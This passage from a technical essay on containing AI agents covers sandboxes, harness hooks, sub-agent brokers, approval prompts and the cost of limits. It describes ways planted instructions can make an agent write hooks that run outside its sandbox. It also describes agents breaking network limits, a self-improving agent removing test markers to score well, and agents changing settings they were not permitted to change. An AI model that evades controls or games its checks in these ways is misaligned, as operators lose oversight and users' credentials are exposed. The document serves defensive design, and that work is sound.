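| Instruction file | Tells the model how to work on the project | Steer later sessions, within their existing permissions |
| Tool list | Names the agent's tools and the commands that start local ones | Make the harness run a command the agent chose |
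| Hook or start-up script | Runs a command at a set moment, such as the start of a session | Run the agent's command without the model requesting it |
| Permission settings | Decide which actions need approval | Remove an approval step |
| Memory | Carries notes from one session to the next | Repeat a planted instruction in every new session |

An edit to an instruction file does the least damage by itself. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, these files influence what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows. Hooks are more dangerous because the harness runs them directly.

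Suppose the online shop's agent may write anywhere in the project directory, and a sandbox stops its commands from writing elsewhere. The agent follows a planted instruction and adds a hook to the project's settings, which is allowed because the settings are in that directory. When the next session starts, the harness reads the settings and runs the hook outside the sandbox, where it can copy the developer's cloud credentials.

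In Claude Code, hooks and local tool servers run with the developer's full access. Anthropic's sandbox for shell commands therefore blocks writes to the agent's settings, hooks and tool list, even in a directory where the agent can otherwise write. It also protects shell start-up files, editor settings and Git's hooks. A developer can't exempt any of these files without turning off all of the sandbox's file restrictions.

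The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's file-editing tools, which follow separate permission rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code never automatically approves a change to a protected file, except in a mode that skips permission prompts and in some planning sessions. In the mode that skips prompts, Claude can also rerun a blocked shell command outside the sandbox without asking, unless such retries are disabled.

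OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar default for Codex, which keeps its settings directory read-only unless the user overrides this. In one example, OpenAI also protects the files that define the container in which an editor opens the project. An agent that could edit those files might be able to choose its own container the next time the developer opened the project.

NVIDIA recommends a stricter rule, under which the agent can never edit its configuration, even with approval, and the user must make every change by hand. This is sensible for hooks and permissions but less convenient for instruction files, which many teams want their agents to keep up to date. An agent can still propose those edits in a pull request.

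Protecting the tool list also achieves little if the agent can replace the program behind a tool's name. Pirch and colleagues recommend that the harness fix its set of tools and record where each one came from. They found that NemoClaw, NVIDIA's secure wrapper for the general-purpose assistant OpenClaw, restricts file access but still lets someone redirect a trusted tool to an untrusted program.

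#### Exceptions and defaults

Some commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers can let them run outside it. Anthropic's example is Docker Compose, which starts containers from a description in the project directory. The agent can write that description and then run the command, which gives it the same control over mounts and privileges as direct access to the Docker engine. Anthropic warns about this and advises making such exceptions as narrow as possible.

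Other people can also plant settings in a project. Anthropic reports three flaws, disclosed to it between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let Claude Code run code before the developer had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in a repository, and a developer who downloaded the repository to review a change triggered the hook by starting Claude Code there. Claude Code now waits for the developer's agreement before it reads a project's settings. An agent that can save changes to a shared repository could use the same method to run code on other developers' machines if they already trust the project. Reviewers should therefore check edits to agent settings as carefully as edits to the release pipeline.

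An organization can avoid depending on project files by setting limits centrally. OpenAI does this for its own use of Codex, allowing only a read-only mode and a mode that can write to the workspace. Claude Code can ignore project settings that would loosen a sandbox an administrator requires. But the sandbox is off by default, and if a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. Administrators who rely on the sandbox should choose the setting that makes Claude Code exit instead.

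### Running the harness inside or outside the sandbox

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) compares running an agent's harness inside the sandbox, alongside the code it executes, with running it elsewhere and sending only commands into the sandbox.

Running the harness in the same container as the generated code is simple and closely matches how developers use agents on their own machines. However, as Mendral, a company that builds agents, points out, the harness's memory and other records are then files in that container. The key for the model's service usually has to be there too. Code that can rewrite the harness can remove its approval steps, so those steps offer no protection against it.

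Chase also quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, who says that no part of such an agent can effectively have more privileges than its shell. The shop might want its agent to search the web without letting generated code contact arbitrary sites. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the generated code can use any network access the search tool has. Moving the harness outside allows the search tool to have access that the sandbox lacks.

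OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends keeping the harness outside the sandbox, so that approvals, audit logs and the records needed for recovery stay in trusted infrastructure. A planted instruction may still cause the harness to use its wider authority. For instance, when a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again without the sandbox, and a tired developer may agree. The harness may also load a settings file from the workspace, as in the hook example.

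Some credentials may have to remain in the sandbox even when the harness runs elsewhere. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that generated code can read the key that connects a sandbox to OpenAI's managed harness. OpenAI limits the damage by restricting that key to connecting environments.

Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork's harness inside the virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely, so Anthropic moved the harness out. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code. It does, but a planted instruction can now influence the harness, which runs outside the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, and it relies on administrators to decide which ones to allow.

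If an agent has deployment access, its harness should run outside the sandbox but have its own restrictions. On a server, the harness can use a service account with narrow permissions and load its settings from storage that the sandbox can't write to. On a laptop, the developer can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which also confines its hooks, file tools and local tool servers.

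### Whether the agent can remove a limit itself

Products described as sandboxes differ greatly in how hard their limits are to get around. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds, March 2026) rates seven kinds of protection on a strength scale from 0 to 4. Its author announced it as a first version awaiting community review.

The table applies the scale to network access, using the definitions in the project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*. The guide covers code inside the sandbox, and the last column adds what an agent could do if it had permission to change the infrastructure.

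| Strength | Example | Can code in the sandbox remove the limit? | Can deployment access remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | The network is open | There is no limit | There is no limit |
| 1: cooperative | A setting asks programs to use a filtering proxy | Yes, by connecting directly | Yes, by changing the setting |
| 2: software-enforced | The system redirects all traffic to a separate proxy | Only through a flaw | Yes, by changing the proxy's rules |
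| 3: kernel-enforced | The host's kernel blocks forbidden addresses | Only through a flaw | Yes, by changing the host's rules |
| 4: structural | The sandbox has no network device | Only by escaping the sandbox | Yes, by starting another sandbox with a network |

An agent that can start its own sandboxes can get around even a structural limit, so a high score doesn't replace the reach calculation. The guide also overstates how permanent kernel enforcement is. It defines level 3 as a limit that even the operator can't weaken during a session, but gives that score to iptables, a Linux firewall whose rules an administrator can change at any time.

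A component's level can depend on what surrounds it. Claude Code uses settings to direct programs to its proxy, and on their own these settings would be cooperative enforcement. On Linux, however, a sandboxed command has no other connection to the network, so a program that ignores the settings can't connect at all.

The guide also limits any product with an escape hatch to a score of 1. Under that rule, Claude Code should score at most 1 unless an administrator disables its option to retry commands outside the sandbox. The announcement nevertheless gives it a 3 for network access. The reviewers may have assumed stricter settings than the defaults, but the announcement doesn't say so.

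Scores for separate protections are most useful in combination. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains that the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network access and credentials each score at least 2. E2B, a cloud sandbox built on Firecracker, has a strong virtual machine but fails this test. It scores 4 for files and 2 for network access but only 1 for credentials, because code in the sandbox can read them.

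The same article rates the network limit that OpenAI's agents broke through in July at level 2. That seems right, since the agents needed a flaw in the package service to get through, and it shows that a score reflects a limit's design rather than the quality of its software. According to the article, nearly all of the taxonomy's product scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. The taxonomy also doesn't measure how quickly operators can respond once a sandbox fails.

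### Starting a sub-agent through a broker

Agents often divide a large task among sub-agents, each with its own instructions and workspace. Starting a sub-agent requires far less than general permission to create workloads, so it is safer for the agent to send a request to a broker, which starts the sub-agent from an approved template.

The broker should give the sub-agent only those permissions that both its parent and its task allow. If the broker does this for every sub-agent, no descendant can have a permission that the first agent lacked. The Coalition for Secure AI supports a similar rule, that delegated authority should "narrow, never expand" each time one agent passes it to another.

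Suppose the shop's operations agent can read the website's logs and restart the website. It asks for a sub-agent to investigate slow payments, and the template for investigations allows reading logs from both the website and the payment service. The sub-agent can read only the website's logs. It can't restart the website, because the task doesn't require that, and it can't read the payment logs, because its parent can't. If the investigation requires the payment logs, someone with authority over them must approve access.

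The broker should compare what the parent and the agent it starts can actually reach, as well as their written permissions. The template must also come from somewhere the parent can't edit.

Giving a sub-agent narrow permissions doesn't stop it from influencing its parent. The investigator might read a planted instruction in a log and report that the website needs restarting, and the parent has permission to restart it. Anthropic warns that a harness creates a new route for prompt injection if it trusts a sub-agent's report more than other tool output. Sub-agents can make their parents safer by reading untrusted text and returning only specific facts, such as an error code and a time, in a format the harness checks.

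### Why a limit on each parent isn't enough

Suppose the broker lets every agent start three others and does not limit the number of generations. The first agent starts three, those three start nine, and the number of new agents triples with each generation. The table compares this with the same rule plus a cap of 20 agents for the whole tree, meaning the first agent and all its descendants.

| Generation | New agents with only a limit per parent | Total with only a limit per parent | Total with a cap on the tree |
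|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 243 | 364 | 20 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 88,573 | 20 |

Every agent in the third column starts no more than three others. If each may also spend $5, total spending across the tree could reach $1,820 by the fifth generation and $442,865 by the tenth. With the cap on the whole tree, the total could not exceed $100.

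Limiting the depth helps, but a tree with three generations below the first agent can still contain 40 agents. If the broker counts only running agents, a parent can also keep replacing sub-agents that finish. The cap in the example therefore counts every agent the tree has ever started. An operator may want a separate, lower cap on how many run at once.

A single spending limit can cover an agent and all the agents that descend from it. If the first agent has $100 and gives a sub-agent $20, it has $80 left for itself and any others. The sub-agent's $20 has to cover its own spending and that of any agents it starts. However they divide the money, the agents together can't spend more than the original $100.

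The broker has to keep these counts itself. It should identify the parent from the credential on the request, because otherwise a sub-agent could claim to be the start of a new tree. It also has to check the total and reserve a place in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive when the tree has 19 agents might both succeed.

Each sub-agent should stop when its task's time limit expires or its parent stops. The broker can then use its records to shut down the whole tree of agents. None of this works if an agent can start others by another route, such as a release pipeline or a key to an outside agent service, because the broker will have no record of those agents.

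### Storage that separate agents share

Agents with no common parent can influence each other through any storage that one can write to and another reads. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents built their message board in a package service. A build cache or image registry can also carry programs from one agent to another, and shared memory can carry instructions.

Memory is difficult to protect because the agent needs to write to it. Pirch and colleagues point out that even summarizing a long conversation can turn an attacker's text into a lasting note. They recommend recording where each entry came from. A harness could then present a note based on a stranger's web page as untrusted text, however old the note is. Permissions should never depend on the contents of memory.

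Ordinary workplace tools can accidentally become shared memory for agents. In February 2026, during a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that made it steal cloud credentials. When staff discussed the prompt on the company's Slack, someone realized that internal agents also read Slack. The staff added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

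The safest default is to give each run its own writable storage and delete it when the run ends. Runs can load common libraries from a read-only copy. A run that produces an image can save it under a name that only that run can use, and a separate service can check the image before publishing it. For an agent that serves several people, Pirch and colleagues suggest keeping a separate workspace and session history for each person.

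An agent's sandbox may already contain files when a run starts. OpenAI's software for building agents can reuse a running sandbox, resume a stopped one, or fill a new one with saved files. When it reuses or resumes a sandbox, the contents may differ from the fresh workspace the developer specified. Remote storage can also connect two new sandboxes if both have permission to write to it. A team can test for shared files by leaving a harmless file in one run and checking whether another run can read it.

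Agents that need to work together can exchange messages through a service that records the sender and limits who may read them. Separate storage can't prevent every form of contact, because two agents with access to the same issue tracker can still leave each other comments there.

### Agents that improve their own code

Some useful systems need to modify themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with one coding agent and repeatedly has it rewrite its own code, while the underlying model stays the same. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps the working versions in an archive, from which it chooses versions to modify further. On SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, its success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

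A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, chooses which version to build on partly by how well each version's descendants perform. This makes sense because a version that scores well itself may be poor at producing better ones.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also showed why an agent shouldn't control its own tests. Its researchers wanted to stop versions of the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version scored well by removing the markers used to detect these false claims. The agent couldn't change the procedure that selected and scored versions, but it could edit code that produced some of the evidence the procedure used.

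OpenClaw is an assistant that can modify itself while running on an ordinary user's machine. According to Pirch and colleagues, assistants of this kind can install new skills or change their own code, often with access to the user's email and files. A bad change can therefore affect real accounts immediately, whereas a research system can discard a bad version before anyone uses it.

An organization can let an agent propose improvements to itself without letting it install them:

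1. The agent writes the new version in a separate copy of its code. The running version and its settings stay read-only.
2. A test service starts the new version in a fresh sandbox without production credentials. The tests and the code that records results stay outside the sandbox.
3. A separate check compares the two versions' tools, permissions and network access. Any increase needs a person's approval, however well the new version scores.
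4. A release identity that neither version can use installs the new version for a small share of the work. It keeps the old one ready to restore.

Some of the tests for the new version should be ones the agent hasn't seen, since it may have learned to pass the familiar ones without getting better at the work. Hidden tests can still miss behaviour that appears only with real users and credentials, so the first installation should be small.

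If a new version of an agent behaves badly, operators should roll back its memory and stored files along with its code. Otherwise, the old version could read notes the new one wrote and repeat the behaviour.

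## What the limits cost legitimate automation

An agent that can't damage a cluster may also be unable to repair it. Stronger isolation can slow down an agent's code, and every approval takes someone's time. How much these drawbacks matter depends partly on how good agents are at the work the limits restrict.

### How well agents repair infrastructure

Researchers usually measure how well agents can operate infrastructure by breaking a running system and asking an agent to fix it. ITBench, an early benchmark, has 94 such scenarios. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), the first agents tested completed only 13.8% of its tasks in site reliability, the work of keeping services running.

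Later scores are much higher, but some benchmarks were too easy to pass. ITBench considers a service repaired when its alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that only kept restarting pods could pass 8 of 18 repair tasks under this rule. AIOpsLab, another early benchmark, checks only that every service is running afterwards, according to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026).

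Both papers introduce stricter tests. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can cope with many faults at once. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes results for ITBench-AA, in which agents look for the cause of a failure in recorded data without touching a live system.

| Benchmark | Task | Agent's access | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Find the causes of 59 recorded failures | Recorded data only | 47% |
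| SREGym | Diagnose and repair 90 failures, one scenario at a time | Any command in the standard Kubernetes tool | 78.5% repaired |
| SRE-Marathon | Handle about 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 19 tools, with a policy check on every change | 2.4% repaired in time |
| Incident-Arena | Make lasting repairs in 20 tasks while traffic continues | Narrow permissions that vary by task | 64.3% passed |

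The SREGym result comes from Stratus, a specialized agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clark and colleagues attribute its success to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again. Stratus both diagnosed and repaired 63.7% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 17.9% of those involving kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked, such as disk errors.

SRE-Marathon's repair rate was very low partly because each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes and the agent got a turn every two minutes. SRE-Marathon also used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform. Incident-Arena tested stronger models, and its best result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

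These scores can't show how much narrow permissions reduce an agent's success, because the models, faults and scoring also differ. Incident-Arena varies the agent's access but uses different tasks at each level of access.

In SREGym, 60% to 72% of agents' tool calls only read from the cluster, and agents typically made 19 to 28 reads before first attempting a repair. An agent with read-only access could therefore do most of the investigation and leave the repair to a person.

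In 448 of the 1,948 failures in Incident-Arena, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. In 261 of these, it changed a part of the system other than the broken one. Incident-Arena hid its checks from the agents, so some may not have known that a setting was off limits. Tighter permissions would have blocked these changes, but the agents might still have failed to find the right repair.

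No agent in SRE-Marathon attempted an explicitly forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets. But one agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna made 35% of its changes outside the services affected by the incident it was working on.

People still do some of this work much better than automated systems. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Requiring a person to approve an agent's repairs sacrifices less useful automation when those repairs often fail than when the agent is reliable.

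### Slower code and slower starts

How much isolation slows an agent down depends on what its code does. *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives approximate figures for gVisor in one healthcare deployment. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, which is little compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to reply. Reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer. That would barely slow an agent that mostly waits for the model, but a test that spends ten minutes reading files would take 12 to 14.

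*Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found in memory tests that gVisor was slower than an ordinary container even before the machine became busy. As the researchers added other workloads, ordinary containers slowed down too, while Firecracker's virtual machines ran at a steady speed. A virtual machine may therefore perform more predictably than a container on a crowded machine.

Virtual machines did less well at serving web pages. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), Kata Containers handled fewer requests than the ordinary container runtime at almost all file sizes. The paper proposes a competing system, so its comparison needs some caution. The comparison in *Sandlock* (2026) needs caution too. It found that even an ordinary Docker container ran the Redis database at about 76% of its normal speed. A company that already uses containers has accepted that slowdown and should count only the additional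 slowdown from stronger isolation.

Starting a sandbox can take much longer than any of these delays, but isolation is rarely the main reason. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container from an image that wasn't yet on the machine and loaded three large libraries. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the libraries. By comparison, *Tracekit Box* reports that Firecracker starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

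A snapshot, which is a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory, avoids most of this wait. Sivaraman and colleagues took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds to restore snapshots that each held one of the libraries. In further tests, restoring took roughly 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. At that rate, a 100-megabyte snapshot would take about 0.6 seconds and a 1,000-megabyte one about 3.4, so putting every library anyone might need into one snapshot loses some of the time saved.

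Operators also can't easily predict which libraries an agent will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions in one study, the agent used new libraries after its first step. If the sandbox blocks all downloads and its image lacks a library the agent needs, the agent has to find another way to do the task. A package mirror reduces this problem but needs the protections described earlier.

*Introducing Agent Sandbox* (Royal, 2025) claims that Google's pool of sandboxes prepared in advance cuts start-up times by up to 90%, to less than a second. This is the vendor's best-case figure for its own service. The pool also uses memory while nobody is working. Twenty waiting sandboxes that each reserve 2 gigabytes tie up 40 gigabytes all day. If they make 200 sessions each start nine seconds sooner, users wait half an hour less in total. That could be worthwhile for a chat assistant but probably not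 for jobs that run overnight.

Some work doesn't fit in a typical sandbox. Fu and colleagues needed privileged containers to run their test clusters. Popular agent sandboxes didn't allow such containers, so the team used cloud virtual machines, each with eight processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. An agent that develops cluster software might need a similar machine, preferably in an account with no access to production.

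### What approval prompts achieve

Developers often find permission prompts more annoying than slow code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The reduction is plausible, because commands that the sandbox already confines no longer need approval.

However, the figure counts prompts and doesn't measure how much time developers saved or whether they made better decisions about the remaining 16. Someone who had already told Claude Code to allow common commands would also see a smaller reduction. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, claims that its own sandbox reduces interruptions by 40%. An interruption isn't necessarily a prompt, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic's sandbox works twice as well.

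Fewer prompts should reduce habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to a request after seeing it many times. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping checks when they were short of time. A tool that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust could therefore give an agent more freedom because its user is tired.

Approval prompts can also be too vague to help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, some of which also involved vague prompts, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. The reports cover only cases of damage,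 so they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

Users who turn off approval prompts can still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users more often approved actions automatically and more often interrupted the agent. Watching the agent and interrupting it when needed may take less effort than answering every prompt, but this approach works poorly for a deletion, which can finish before the user reacts.

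Habituation seems to affect code review as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Reviews also took about 3.5 times as long to arrive. The paper suggests that requests waited longer in a queue and got less attention once a reviewer opened them.

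Reviewers may instead have learned which changes were safe. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over that period, and the agents' changes didn't get larger, which makes habituation more likely. But changes can become easier to check without getting smaller, and the study counted approvals, not harmful changes that reviewers missed.

Someone also has to maintain the limits. A new tool may need a new role, and a service that moves to another address may need a change to the allowlist. Podala Narasimha warns that layered controls produce many separate policies that can become inconsistent, so teams need to test for this. If fixing an outdated rule takes days, developers will be tempted to replace it with a much broader one.

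### Forty changes a day

Suppose agents at the online shop propose 40 production changes a day, and a colleague spends five minutes reviewing each one, for a total of 200 minutes. If the shop approves 30 routine changes in advance, reviewing the other ten takes 50 minutes, which saves 150 minutes a day.

In return, the shop accepts the risk that one of those 30 unreviewed changes is harmful. Over 250 working days, the agents make 7,500 routine changes. If one in a thousand is harmful, that is about 7.5 harmful changes, and a reviewer who catches 80% of them would stop six. Advance approval saves 625 hours of work over the same period but lets those six through.

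The shop saves time overall if the six harmful changes cause less than about 104 hours of work each, on average. If tired reviewers would have caught only 20% of harmful changes, review would have stopped 1.5 a year, and the break-even point rises to about 417 hours per change. Poor reviews therefore strengthen the case for advance approval, but also for improving the reviews.

The shop should approve a change in advance only if an automatic rule can limit its worst effect. The average effect can be misleading, because five of the six changes might each take ten minutes to undo while the sixth deletes every order. Adding one copy of the website would qualify if the cluster enforces a maximum number of copies, but changing the website's container image would not.

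The one-in-a-thousand rate also applies only to ordinary mistakes. An attacker who knows which changes skip review can plant instructions to make those changes several times in one day. A daily limit on each type of change would reduce this risk.

Podala Narasimha suggests giving agents different levels of autonomy according to the action and where it takes place.

| Action | Development | Staging, a rehearsal copy of production | Production |
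|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

This is a sensible starting point, but a harmless deletion and a dangerous edit can both occur in production. The shop's 30 routine changes would need an exception in the third row. Letting agents read records automatically isn't always safe either, since some records contain customer data or passwords.

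Podala Narasimha proposes tying any required approval to the exact tool and arguments, and making it expire. An agent approved to restart the website couldn't use that approval an hour later to restart the payment service.

### Repairs that can't wait

Approval costs more during an outage because customers have to wait too. If a shop loses $300 a minute and its on-call engineer takes 15 minutes to respond, the wait costs $4,500. An agent that could fix the problem in two minutes without approval would save $3,900 of that. But if it makes the wrong change, the outage may last longer or spread to another service.

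One way to avoid the wait is to give the agent a fixed list of small actions. *ARBITER* (2026) describes a system that allows four kinds of action: limited changes to the number of copies, limited changes to resources, removing a single pod so that Kubernetes can place it elsewhere, and rollback. A separate component checks each request against the limits and applies it only to the named target. It saves the previous state before making a reversible change. After adding copies or processor time, it watches the pods and restores that state if too many stop being ready.

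A pod can be ready while customers still can't pay, so the shop should also monitor successful purchases. A rollback can't undo some effects, such as an email the program has already sent, so the list should contain actions with limited effects rather than every action that someone could technically reverse.

Rollback belongs near the top of such a list. SRE-Marathon includes two runs with the same kind of fault, a reference to a bad image. In one, the agent returned the service to its previous version three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other, Claude Code first tried two ineffective settings changes and another change that the policy check refused, then tried a rollback too late for it to count.

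The agent also needs a rule for when to stop. Podala Narasimha proposes handing the problem to a person after several failed repairs of the same service, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that triggered the alert. The shop should contact the engineer when the agent starts, so that a failed attempt doesn't delay human help.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes testing a repair in a simulation first, which can catch some side effects on other services. But the test takes time, and the simulation may lack the condition that caused the outage. Simulation is most useful when the team already understands the cause of the outage but the repair is too risky for the fixed list.

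An engineer may need to give the agent temporary emergency access to handle an unfamiliar failure. The agent must not be able to declare the emergency itself, since someone could plant a false log line to make it do so. The engineer should name the affected service and choose a role that covers only that service. A trusted service can then issue a credential that expires and record every request in a log the agent can't edit.

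The access can be brief. Agents in Incident-Arena made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes, and those that found the complete repair usually made the remaining changes soon after. Fifteen minutes might be a reasonable first limit, with an extension if the engineer sees progress.

Expiry doesn't undo what the agent did while it had access. If the emergency role let the agent create accounts or start workloads, the agent could leave behind another way in. The role should exclude those permissions where possible, and after the repair someone should compare the system with its earlier state. A log helps with that comparison only if it covers every system the agent could change.

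For most urgent repairs, the shop should try the fixed list first and use emergency access only when an engineer is already involved. Waiting for approval still makes sense when the repair could destroy data, because lost orders may cost more than a longer outage.

### Narrow tools or a sandbox

Not every agent needs the full set of limits. Octopus Deploy, a company that sells deployment software, distinguishes general-purpose agents on a developer's computer from shared agents built for one task. It argues that the term "sandbox" means little for a shared agent, because the model can act only through its tools, which are usually ordinary web services, and companies already know how to control access to those.

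This argument works well when an agent has only two tools, one that reads a service's logs and one that restarts it. If the restart tool accepts only approved service names and has a narrow role, putting the model's harness in a virtual machine adds little, and the effort would be better spent on the tools. Octopus Deploy has an interest in presenting deployment as a matter of well-managed tools, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its products.

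The argument is weaker when a tool runs code. NVIDIA points out that a harness can inspect a command before it runs, but can't control other programs that the command starts. Operating system limits still apply to those programs.

A tool that was never meant to run code may still run it because of a flaw, as Hugging Face's data workers did in July. A narrow role doesn't protect other programs on the same machine when that happens, so an agent that runs generated code and can change production needs a sandbox as well as narrow tools.

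### When a limit pays

A limit is worth having if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Over a year, the condition is:

*N* × *p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

*N* is the number of actions the limit applies to, and *p* is the chance that an action would be harmful without the limit. *s* is the share of harmful actions the limit stops, and *L* is the average loss from a harmful action. *C* covers computing, reviews, maintenance and the value of useful work that the limit delays or prevents.

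A limit that costs $10,000 a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 million loss by more than one percentage point. If a virtual machine adds 0.3 seconds to each of 200 sessions a day, the total delay is one minute a day, so it can be worth using even when an escape is very unlikely. Reviewing the shop's 30 routine changes takes 150 minutes a day, so it has to prevent much more harm to be worthwhile.

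Overlapping limits need separate estimates. If the cluster already blocks commands that would shut down the website, a reviewer who would also have caught that mistake adds nothing in that case. For a second limit, *s* should count only the harm that the first would miss, including when the first is broken or switched off.

When deciding how much to spend on containment, a company may also leave out losses that fall on others, as when Hugging Face had to clean up after OpenAI's agents in July. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little. The calculation should include losses to customers and outside companies, even when they have no say in how the agent is configured.

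The hardest values to find are *p* and *s*. There seem to be no published figures for how often production agents make harmful changes, or for how many of those changes reviewers catch. None of the benchmarks here runs the same repair tasks with both broad and narrow permissions, so they don't show how much useful work a restriction prevents. These studies also don't report how many hours teams spend keeping the policies up to date.

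A company can estimate some of these values. It can recreate past incidents in a test cluster and run the same agent with a narrow role and then a broader one. To estimate how much reviewers catch, it can add known harmful changes to the review queue and block their release even if the reviewer approves them. A few dozen such tests are too few to estimate the chance of a rare disaster, but they could show that reviewers miss half of the harmful changes.
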